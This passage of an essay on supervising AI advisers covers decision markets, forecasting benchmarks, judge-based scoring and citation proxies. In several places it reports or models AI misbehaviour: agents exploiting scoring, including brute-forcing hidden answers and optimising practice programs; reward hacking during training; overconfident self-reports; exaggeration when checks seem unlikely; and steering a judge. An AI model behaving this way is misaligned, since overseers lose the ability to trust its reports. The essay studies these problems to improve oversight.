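- The 2014 paper by Chen and colleagues has the decision maker ask one expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts. With suitable payments, the expert's best recommendation is also the decision maker's preferred option, and no random choice is necessary. The laboratory could reward the AI when the recommended programme succeeds, for example. But it wouldn't get honest forecasts for the alternatives, and a very capable system might learn to make results look good.
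- *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses two or more forecasters who compete for a fixed total reward. Steering towards an easy option gains nothing, because it is just as easy for the rival. The paper proves that the best option wins in any equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing strategy alone. This is promising for AI, since developers can run two systems cheaply, but two copies of one model may share the same mistaken belief about which option is best.
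- *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) scores forecasts of something observable for every option. The laboratory could run a one-month pilot of all three programmes and score the AI's forecasts of the pilots. The scores would then be only as relevant as the pilots.

All this assumes that the adviser cares only about its score. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier considers experts who also want a particular decision, and proposes rules that compensate them when the decision goes the other way, so that they have no reason to distort their forecasts. Using these rules on an AI would require knowing roughly which decisions it prefers and how strongly, and supervisors who knew that would already have solved much of the problem of supervising it.

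The proofs show which incentives are right, but not whether a learning system will respond to them. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulates agents that hold different pieces of information and learn from strictly proper decision scores. The agents face a series of choices and see only the result of the option taken each time. The simulations suggest that such scores can train a group of agents to make good choices, though these agents are much simpler than a language model giving advice.

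### Replaying the game

Real decisions can't be replayed to see what a different choice would have caused, so *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the strategy game Freeciv to score causal forecasts directly. Merrill and colleagues also used Freeciv in their work on probability distributions.

1. Software pauses a game at turn 60 and writes a report on it, with six maps and about 300 lines of text on each civilisation's government, treasury, technologies and cities.
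2. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing in the copy. In one experiment they switch a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they add 500 gold to its treasury. (The Komi, the largest civilisation in one sample game, have 261 gold at turn 60, so this is a large gift.)
3. A model reads the report and forecasts later states of the game, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. It forecasts once without being told of any change, and once on the condition that the change happens.
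4. The software plays the altered game to the end and scores both forecasts against what happens there.

The researchers call the difference between the two scores the intervention gain. It is positive if information about the change made the model's forecast more accurate for the altered game. All nine models had a positive average gain in both experiments, between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold. These gains are substantial compared with the 0.025 gap between the public and superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2024.

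A model might forecast differently just because a question contains an "if". To test this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models, a placebo condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, close to its 0.169 with no condition. With the real condition, a switch to a republic, its score was 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not only its wording.

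That conclusion seems right, but 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Opus may have adjusted its forecasts in the right direction but not nearly enough, or it may have adjusted them wrongly, and the placebo test can't show which happened. The positive gains for the other nine models are also weaker evidence of causal understanding than they seem. A model could respond to any big change by moving all its forecasts towards 50%, which would improve its score in the altered game if its original forecasts were too confident there. Comparing the models with this crude adjustment would show how much of their gains came from understanding republics.

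The models weren't very good at forecasting the unaltered games either. Over thousands of yes-or-no questions, the nine models' average scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had no trouble reading the reports, since they scored below 0.032 on questions about the current turn. Models that did better on the game also tended to do better on ForecastBench's database questions, with a correlation of 0.43 across 30 models, so the game measures some of the same skill.

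Lee and colleagues describe their causal experiments as demonstrations that are too small to be a proper benchmark of interventions. They add that Freeciv is a simplified world with fixed rules and scripted computer players, so skill at forecasting the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

Two proposed extensions would make the method much more useful. At present each outcome comes from a single continuation of the game, so luck affects it, as in real life. Playing each version of the game many times would make it possible to estimate the underlying probabilities. If becoming a republic raises a civilisation's chance of some success from 50% to 60%, detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 400 runs with the republic and as many without it, which is feasible for a game.

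The other extension would score ordinary conditional forecasts using many games in which civilisations became republics on their own. Those civilisations may do better simply because they were already ahead in technology. A researcher could ask a model both what usually happens to republics and what would happen if a particular civilisation were forced to become one. A model that gave the same answer to both would be confusing the two kinds of forecast, and its scores would show it. This comparison is not yet part of the benchmark.

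### How AI handles conditional questions now

There is little evidence from real events. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions, probably in 2025, and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models did not seem to fully understand what conditional questions meant. The blog gives no figures, and the Institute does not appear to have published any.

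The result probably does not come from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's main benchmark. In October 2025, the Institute listed only ordinary yes-or-no questions from databases and markets on the benchmark. The original version also asked for the probability of each combination of answers to two questions, and models did worse on these than on single questions. Those probabilities imply a conditional probability, by the rule behind the conditional consistency check, but a model could do badly on combinations for other reasons, such as multiplying incorrectly.

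The Institute's researchers expect models to improve gradually at conditional forecasting, with no sudden point at which they understand it. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the researchers thought AI was still worse at it than top superforecasters and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. They were working on a new benchmark, with results expected within months. Parity on ForecastBench therefore does not establish parity in giving advice. An experimenter who wants a system that is clearly better than its supervisor at conditional questions has to measure the gap first.

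### Decision forecasts

FutureSearch sells a product called decision forecasts that addresses the causal question. A user describes an outcome and some options, such as donating $0, $100 or $1,000 to an organisation, and the company's usual forecaster gives a forecast for each option. FutureSearch adds instructions for the AI to imagine that it is in the room with the decision maker and will influence the choice. The AI should also treat each option as a separate hypothetical and count all the consequences, including how other people react. For instance, a grant may attract other funders.

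FutureSearch says that the forecasts are causal only if four assumptions hold:

1. A specific person is deciding.
2. That person supplies the context.
3. The decision is soon.
4. The decision is hard to reverse.

FutureSearch presents these as lessons from practice, without a theory, but they might work because a conditional forecast equals the causal one if the choice tells the forecaster nothing else about the world. Suppose a grantmaker has read an application and the AI hasn't. The AI may then take her decision to fund the project as a sign that it is good, and credit the grant with success that is due to the project's quality. If the AI has read the same application, her decision tells it much less. If the decision is due soon, there is little time for an outside event to cause it, and if one person decides, the AI doesn't have to work out what could have changed a committee's mind.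 The last assumption instead keeps the options distinct, because "no grant" means little if she can award it next month.

The pause fails the test because no single person decides what Congress passes, and FutureSearch says it did not fix that example. The laboratory's choice fits the test better, since one director could choose the programme this month, give the AI all three proposals and commit the money. But she may have private doubts that are not in the proposals, and she may not know how much those doubts influence her.

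FutureSearch reports no test of whether the forecasts are causally accurate. Based on the reasoning it has seen, it judges the forecasts to be as good as a great human forecaster's advice, and it cites its forecaster's track record. That record may show skill on ordinary questions, but a forecaster can be excellent at those and still mistake correlation for causation.

A grantmaker could run a causal test by drawing lots among applications that she finds equally deserving, funding half of them and comparing the results with the forecasts. If a grant raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, she would need nearly 400 funded and 400 unfunded projects to detect that reliably. Few grantmakers have that many equally deserving applications. Freeciv would be a cheaper place to start, because researchers could compare a model's forecasts there under FutureSearch's instructions with its forecasts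 under plain conditional wording.

Such a test is also limited, because "the effect of a donation" can mean several things. FutureSearch's writer admits to having once treated it as one well-defined quantity. An anonymous gift can't attract other donors through the giver's reputation, and a donor who also advises the organisation has more effect than one who only sends money. A supervisor has to specify which effect she means before anyone can judge whether a forecast was right.

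### Advice that outcomes can score

How much of a piece of advice we can score from outcomes depends mainly on who or what picks the option and whether anyone can repeat the choice.

| Kind of advice | Example | What outcomes can score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of an event that the decision does not affect | Will a rival laboratory publish its results by June? | The forecast |
| Forecast that depends on an event outside the user's control | If export controls tighten, how much will this company earn? | The forecast, if the condition occurs |
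| Repeated choice, made at random | Which reminder letter gets more patients to attend? | The average effect, after many cases |
| Choice in a simulation | Should the Komi become a republic at turn 60? | The forecast for every option |
| Single choice in the real world | Which of three research programmes should we fund? | The forecast for the chosen option, from one outcome |

A conditional forecast is the right tool for the second row. A company that can't influence export controls only wants to prepare for them, so it doesn't matter whether the controls cause its losses or both have a common cause.

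The last row contains most of the advice for which people would want superhuman judgment. Supervisors can't use outcomes to score the comparison between options, so an AI could have an excellent record on the programmes it recommended while regularly overlooking better ones. Someone who had practised only on ordinary forecasting questions would have had no reason to look for this, because those questions don't include alternatives.

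Supervisors could practise the comparison on games that can be replayed. Each supervisor could read a report on a game and an AI's argument for one of several interventions, then decide whether to follow the AI's recommendation. The experimenters could then play out every option hundreds of times to check her decision. They could also plant arguments that, like the one about the pause, treat a common cause as an effect, and record how often she notices the error.

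The gap in skill between human supervisors and models may not yet be large enough in this game. Lee and colleagues had ten people forecast 24 quantities from these reports, and even their average forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Such people would be suitably weak supervisors, but a model that scores worse than 50% on an altered game is not yet good enough to be worth supervising.

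## Judgments that no event settles, such as the value of research

The laboratory wants research that turns out to have been worth doing, and no event will settle whether it was. The forecast that the second programme has a 45% chance of producing a working method within five years therefore leaves out most of what the laboratory wants to know.

The value of a piece of research depends on later work. A programme might fail to produce its method but leave behind a measuring technique that another laboratory uses ten years later on a harder problem. It would be judged a failure after five years but not after fifteen. The programme's value also depends on what the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere, which nobody observes. And people disagree about the standard, as when one director wants results she can use next year and another wants to understand why her systems behave as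 they do. A complete history of the next fifty years would not show which of them is right.

Questions that nobody can check are common. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) includes among them the effects of policies and forecasts about a future that nobody asking will live to see. Incentives also fail when the event being forecast would wipe out the forecaster's reward. Suppose a firm promises to pay an adviser at the end of the quarter for an accurate estimate of its risk of bankruptcy. She does best by reporting zero whatever she believes, because she gets paid only if the firm survives. Forecasts of global catastrophes have the same problem.

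Researchers have tried to replace the missing outcome with a judge's later verdict, with other people's forecasts, and with measurable proxies such as citations.

### Forecasting a judge's verdict

A forecaster can predict what a careful person will conclude after studying a question. The prediction can be scored once that person gives a verdict, even if the question itself never resolves. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial of this idea, in which the judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books.

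1. Van Nostrand picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate had favoured industry more than the Continent's. She spent three minutes on each claim and gave a first estimate of how credible it was.
2. Forecasters predicted what she would say about each claim after roughly 45 minutes of research, and wrote comments with their sources and reasons. Their pay depended on how much they improved on the group's combined forecast.
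3. The organisers drew eight of the ten claims at random, and Van Nostrand spent six hours researching those eight. She worked from the forecasters' comments, from which the organisers had removed all probabilities and opinions.
4. After reaching her verdicts she read the full comments and forecasts. She was free to change her mind but did not.

The random draw matters most for supervision. The forecasters didn't know which claims she would check, so they had reason to do their best on all of them. If each claim has a chance π of being checked and a checked claim scores S, the expected score is π × S. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant doesn't change which answer is best, so forecasters still do best by answering honestly when she checks eight claims out of a hundred. Lehmann similarly argues that people who forecast whether ten studies will replicate have a reason to be honest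 about all ten if someone might repeat just one of them. But with an 8% chance of a check, the organisers would have to pay 12.5 times as much for each checked claim to match the expected reward from checking every claim.

The 19 forecasters from the organisers' network predicted Van Nostrand's judgments well. Their combined forecast had an average log score of −0.5 (apparently in base 2), roughly what a forecaster gets for giving 70% to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates and a group of online crowdworkers both scored about −4, which is like giving 5% to something that happens.

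A forecast from the 19 forecasters cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* puts the ratio of benefit to cost at about 73%, which implies that the forecasters supplied nearly 90% of the information that her own research did. Most of that information came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have been good value.

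All these figures measure accuracy against Van Nostrand's average verdict. If she trusts one school of historians too much, a forecaster who knows this will predict her mistake and outscore one who is right about history. Forecasters who share her background may also share her blind spots, and the score would count that shared bias as accuracy. The crowdworkers didn't know who the judge would be, so some of the gap between the groups may come from knowing more about Van Nostrand rather than more about the Industrial Revolution.

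The forecasters also influenced the verdicts they were predicting. One of them wrote that the claim about Britain's legal climate was probably true, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the monarchy and strengthened the merchants. The organisers deleted the opinion but kept the material on the two events. That material still favoured "true", and a judge with 45 minutes for a claim will rely on the sources she is given. The organisers warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy. An AI with superhuman judgment could exploit this far more effectively. If it both gathers the judge's evidence and predicts her verdict, it can score well by steering her towards its prediction. She could research the claim without its help, but then she would be worst informed on the hard questions, where she most needs help.

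A judge's verdict also brings back the dependence on expert opinion that forecasting questions avoid. As a partial remedy, the organisers suggest asking forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions of the judge's verdicts, because someone who predicts her reliably and still disagrees with her probably knows something that she doesn't. These disagreements would at least show a supervisor which verdicts to examine. But no score rewards the AI for stating its own belief honestly, because only its prediction of the judge's verdict can be checked.

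### Scoring forecasters against one another

Without a trusted judge, the organisers can compare forecasters with each other. The simplest method pays people when their answers match. Lehmann uses a picture of an Iberian lynx to illustrate the problem with this method. Someone who recognises the species has a better chance of being paid if she just writes "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. Paying for matching answers makes people guess what is commonly known, and a system with superhuman judgment would constantly know things that its partners don't.

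Reciprocal scoring reduces this problem by splitting the forecasters into two groups and paying each group according to how close its median forecast comes to the other's. A group's median is often more accurate than its members' individual forecasts, so the best way to predict the other group's median may be to work out the truth.

Lehmann reviews a 2021 trial of this method by Ezra Karger and others, which assigned 1,284 people to one of three payment schemes for ten forecasting tasks: a flat fee, a proper score against the outcomes, or reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than the flat fee and only slightly less accurate ones than the proper score, a difference that chance could explain. This is the best evidence for the method, but the participants predicted the forecasts of a team of superforecasters, rather than two ordinary groups predicting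 each other. The superforecasters were scored against real outcomes, so the test still depended on those outcomes indirectly. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how COVID-19 policies would affect deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody can check whether either was right.

People can also game such schemes. In another experiment that Lehmann describes, Gao and colleagues (2014) had people repeatedly play a simple game that paid them when their reports agreed in the right way. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while people paid a flat fee reported more honestly. Copies of one AI model might not need time to learn to coordinate, because they already tend to give similar answers.

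Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that never needs an outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, say 5%, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast, r, then stands in for the truth, because that forecaster has seen the most information. Someone who moved the forecast from p to q receives:

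Payment = r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if it closes at 80% and loses 0.09 if it closes at 50%. Forecasters who all repeat the previous forecast earn nothing, which removes the easiest way to collude. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because someone near the end could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster, whose forecast determines the payments.

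Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, so each forecaster does best by being honest if the others are. The proof assumes that all forecasters share the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly, and have private information that is independent given the truth. This last assumption means that if the answer is yes, for example, one forecaster getting a misleading clue doesn't make another more likely to get one.

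AI systems would probably break that last assumption. If 11 forecasters each have a separate source that is right 70% of the time, any two of them agree only 58% of the time, but the majority is right 92% of the time. If all 11 use the same source, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time. Someone who can see only the agreement would prefer the second group, which is much less accurate. AI models that learned from largely the same text are more like the second group than the first. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models' research ideas were highly similar, even across different models.

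Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for eliciting answers that nobody can verify and doesn't yet recommend using any of them, because the evidence is sparse and participants rarely understand how they earn their rewards. Forecasting questions would be a sensible way to collect more evidence. Researchers could run a self-resolving market on questions that do resolve, pay the forecasters without waiting for the outcomes, and later compare the market's final forecasts with those outcomes. A good result would be reassuring only for subjects where forecasters share about as many mistakes as they do in the test.

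### Proxies for value

A proxy is something measurable that tends to go with value. For research, the usual proxy is citations, which show how often later papers refer to a paper. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, paired papers from the same field and period and trained models to tell from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a model to sort computer science ideas into five levels by citations per year, with the top level starting at 40.

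Other researchers test predictions of experimental results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models a research goal and two ideas and had them predict which idea scored better on a published benchmark. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and human experts on 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology.

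| Study | What the models predicted | Correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Which of two papers has more citations | 82.7% (trained) | GPT-5.4 Thinking, 81.6% |
| Kale and colleagues | Citation level, out of five | 48.0% (trained) | GPT-5, 27.7% |
| Mule and colleagues | Which of two ideas does better on a benchmark | 77.1% (trained) | GPT-5, 61.1% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Results of laboratory experiments | 14–26% (untrained) | Human experts, about 20% |

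Models can predict some proxies quite well, and training helps. The judge that Tong and colleagues trained on citations also picked the paper with the higher review score at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 88.5% of the time, and the one with more online attention 86.3% of the time. The gains from training persisted when both papers came from the same researcher, so the authors' fame can't fully explain them.

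But a proxy for value can rise when value doesn't. In one example, the trained judge compared a paper on a training algorithm with a paper on generating training data, and correctly chose the algorithm paper. It reasoned partly that algorithms stay useful while data methods change quickly, which is a judgment about value. It also considered publication dates and "citation momentum", which concern how papers collect citations. The score rewards both kinds of reasoning equally. Review scores and online attention don't show which kind led to the correct choice, since a fashionable topic could raise both of them along with citations.

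The difference matters more when developers train an AI to produce ideas. Tong and colleagues used their judge to reward a second model, whose ideas then beat those of its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. Three other AI models decided the comparisons, and nobody carried out any of the ideas, a limitation Tong and colleagues acknowledge. Kale and colleagues similarly trained a generator on predicted citations, and the share of its ideas that a majority vote rated as high-impact rose from 31% to 52%. A laboratory that took advice from such a system would get research programmes that look like highly cited papers, and would still have to judge whether they were any good.

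Benchmark results are harder to fake than popularity, but a method can lead a benchmark that nobody needs. Replication shows that a finding is true, but plenty of true findings weren't worth the trouble. In the study by Mule and colleagues, the most accurate model gave only a verdict and was right 77% of the time, while a version that also explained its verdict was right 71% of the time. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise models by reading their reasons. When the researchers first tried to train reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, the model consistently found ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly, so they had to start from examples of good reasoning.

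IdeaTaste uses a whole field's later choices as its proxy for the value of research. Zhong and colleagues had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature of four research areas as it stood at the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with papers published from January to August 2026. They used the similarity of the new human papers to one another as the human level. The models reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They often chose the same problems as the human researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches. The six included lightweight models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may do better.

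An unusual proposal could be a good one that the field has missed, so Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings, especially for their expected chance of success, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas. This is sensible evidence about today's models, but it would be much weaker evidence about a system with better judgment than the reviewers, because the reviewers belong to the field whose choices set the standard.

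### When the real test differs from the practice test

The hidden test score is the proxy closest to value, because engineers want work that holds up under conditions they haven't tried. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. An agent could test its work on the cases provided, but the final score came from hidden cases. Each model then read the log of its own run and forecast its hidden score.

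All 14 models overestimated their scores, by 21 points out of 100 on average and by 40 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the hidden score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 55% of the time. The agents' work scored about 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the provided ones, while the agents had predicted a drop of only 5.5 points.

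Their forecasts still helped to rank different attempts at the same task. Choosing the attempt with the best forecast captured 41% of the improvement that choosing with hindsight would have given. So an adviser may rank its plans usefully while badly overrating all of them. That would be good enough for the laboratory to choose one of its three programmes, but not to decide whether any of them deserves funding.

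The drop averaged about 11 points when the hidden and provided cases came from the same source, and 24 when the hidden cases differed by design. Two tasks required models to work on unfamiliar machines or in unfamiliar regions. The agents forecast scores of 75 to 82 on these tasks and got 24 to 33. On the task with machines, every attempt scored perfectly on the provided data, so the practice test couldn't rank them.

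Extra checking didn't solve this. In half the runs, agents noted a risk that their work would not generalise, but their forecasts were as overconfident as those from the other runs. When Cole and colleagues gave some agents another hour and told them to validate every change, hidden scores did not improve, because the agents checked against the same limited cases.

Resolvable forecasting questions are like the provided cases in OWE-Bench, and the value of research is like a hidden case that nobody will ever score. OWE-Bench measures engineering, so the size of the gap may not carry over to judgment about research. But it shows that a system can do well wherever its work can be checked and much worse elsewhere, without detecting the drop.

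### Whether skill and honesty carry over

The case for using forecasting questions to study unresolvable judgments starts from the reasoning they share. Forecasting whether a parliament will pass a bill and judging a research programme both require finding comparable cases, weighing conflicting evidence and noticing missing facts. There is some evidence that this kind of skill transfers between fields. When Tong and colleagues trained a version of their citation judge on computer science papers alone, its accuracy on physics papers rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. Training on the full range of fields, including physics, raised it to 81.2%. Computer science alone therefore produced about 40% of the full gain, even though the task and the kind of answer were identical.

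A forecaster's honesty on resolvable questions might extend to unresolvable ones if it can't tell which questions will be scored. Experimenters could mix the two kinds, score only the resolvable questions, and hope that the system answers both in the same way. Drawing Van Nostrand's claims at random relies on the same principle.

How well this works depends on what the system believes about the chance of a check. Let w be that chance and p the probability the system believes. Scoring costs it w(q − p)² on average if it states q. Now suppose that people also like confident advice, and that the system gains c(q − p) from overstating its case. Its best exaggeration is then:

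q − p = c/(2w)

If c is 0.02 (an invented number), a system that is certain it will be checked exaggerates by one percentage point. A system that puts the chance of a check at 10% exaggerates by ten points, and one that puts it at 2% exaggerates by up to fifty. Experimenters can offset this by dividing the score by the chance of a check, as in the decision markets, but this is impossible when that chance is zero.

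So the system must not be able to recognise a question that will never resolve. With ordinary wording it easily could, since "Will the central bank raise its rate before 31 March?" contains a date and an obvious source, while "Is this research direction valuable?" contains neither. Nothing in the wording of Van Nostrand's claims could have revealed which ones would resolve, because the organisers made the draw after the forecasts were in. That design needs questions that someone could settle, even if doing so is expensive, so it would work for choosing which of a hundred published findings to replicate. It doesn't work for the value of a research programme unless the organisers accept a judge's verdict as the answer, with the drawbacks of doing so.

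A capable system may also look for clues about how its work will be scored. Cole and colleagues found attempts to exploit the scoring in only 38 of their 2,912 runs, including one in which GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to recover hidden answers by brute force. But the agents in these experiments at least had a hidden score to earn. Less deliberate behaviour could do more harm. On another task, the same model sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that ran them. An adviser could similarly learn to be careful only with questions that look like forecasting questions, without intending to deceive.

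Forecasting skill may fail to carry over to judging research for simpler reasons. Knowing how often similar bills pass helps a forecaster predict whether a bill will pass. Judging a research programme also requires imagining what else people could try and having a view of what matters, neither of which affects a forecast of a bill. A forecaster who is too confident about parliaments gets bad scores until she changes, but without such feedback, someone who overrates elegant theories can do so for a whole career.

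A supervisor loses the same feedback. If she has learned from past questions that events the AI gives an 80% chance happen only 60% of the time, she can correct its next forecast about a bill, but she can't tell whether the same correction applies to its opinion of a research programme. Methods that don't depend on outcomes, such as looking for a missing fact or for contradictions between forecasts, are more likely to carry over. Her sense of her own limits might carry over too. When Sehwag and colleagues asked human experts to predict the results of experiments, the experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how predictable they rated a question or how confident they said they were. These models,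 which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may be better at recognizing their limits.

### Forecasters and AI progress

Forecasting skill can transfer poorly between subjects, even when events settle the answers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The blog lists as one failure their forecast, in the summer of 2026, of only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which 169 people made forecasts in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts both underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Both groups still did much better overall than educated members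 of the public, so they had real general skill, but it didn't prevent their errors in these two fields.

Some experts reply that these misses amount to a single error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together. Suppose ten questions about AI each have a 10% chance of resolving "yes". If they were independent, five or more would resolve "yes" only about 0.16% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the forecasters. If they all depended on one underlying question, such as whether progress would speed up, all ten would resolve "yes" 10% of the time. The misses could then come from one piece of bad luck rather than incompetence, and the forecasters might do better from now on.

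This is a fair point about any one year, but it is less convincing for a bias that lasted from 2022 to 2026, since the forecasters saw their earlier errors and could have adjusted. Astral Codex Ten describes another explanation. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it a little for the present case. In AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, scaling laws, may have done better. Scaling laws describe how models improve regularly as developers use more computing power and data. If this explanation is right, forecasting skill depends partly on the past being a good guide. Research programmes have few precedents, so forecasting them may be more like forecasting AI than forecasting parliamentary bills.

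A correlated error is also a problem for a supervisor, even if it leaves the forecaster's reputation intact. If the laboratory's three programmes all concern AI, one mistaken assumption about the pace of progress could distort the AI's opinion of all three, whereas mistakes on 50 unrelated questions would average out. Instructing the AI to assume something else doesn't seem to help. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that a forecasting AI asked to assume that progress will be fast raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what else would follow.

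Forecasters discovered this bias only by comparing their forecasts with events. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether forecasting skill carries over to questions that never resolve, and such a test would need another standard of truth. Old questions might provide one. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal way to test long-term forecasts is to use an AI with no knowledge of modern events, since people already know what happened. Such an AI could read research proposals from 1930 and advise a supervisor who also didn't know how they turned out. Historians would then judge which proposals had been valuable. They would know far more than any judge in 1930 could, but would still disagree about some proposals.
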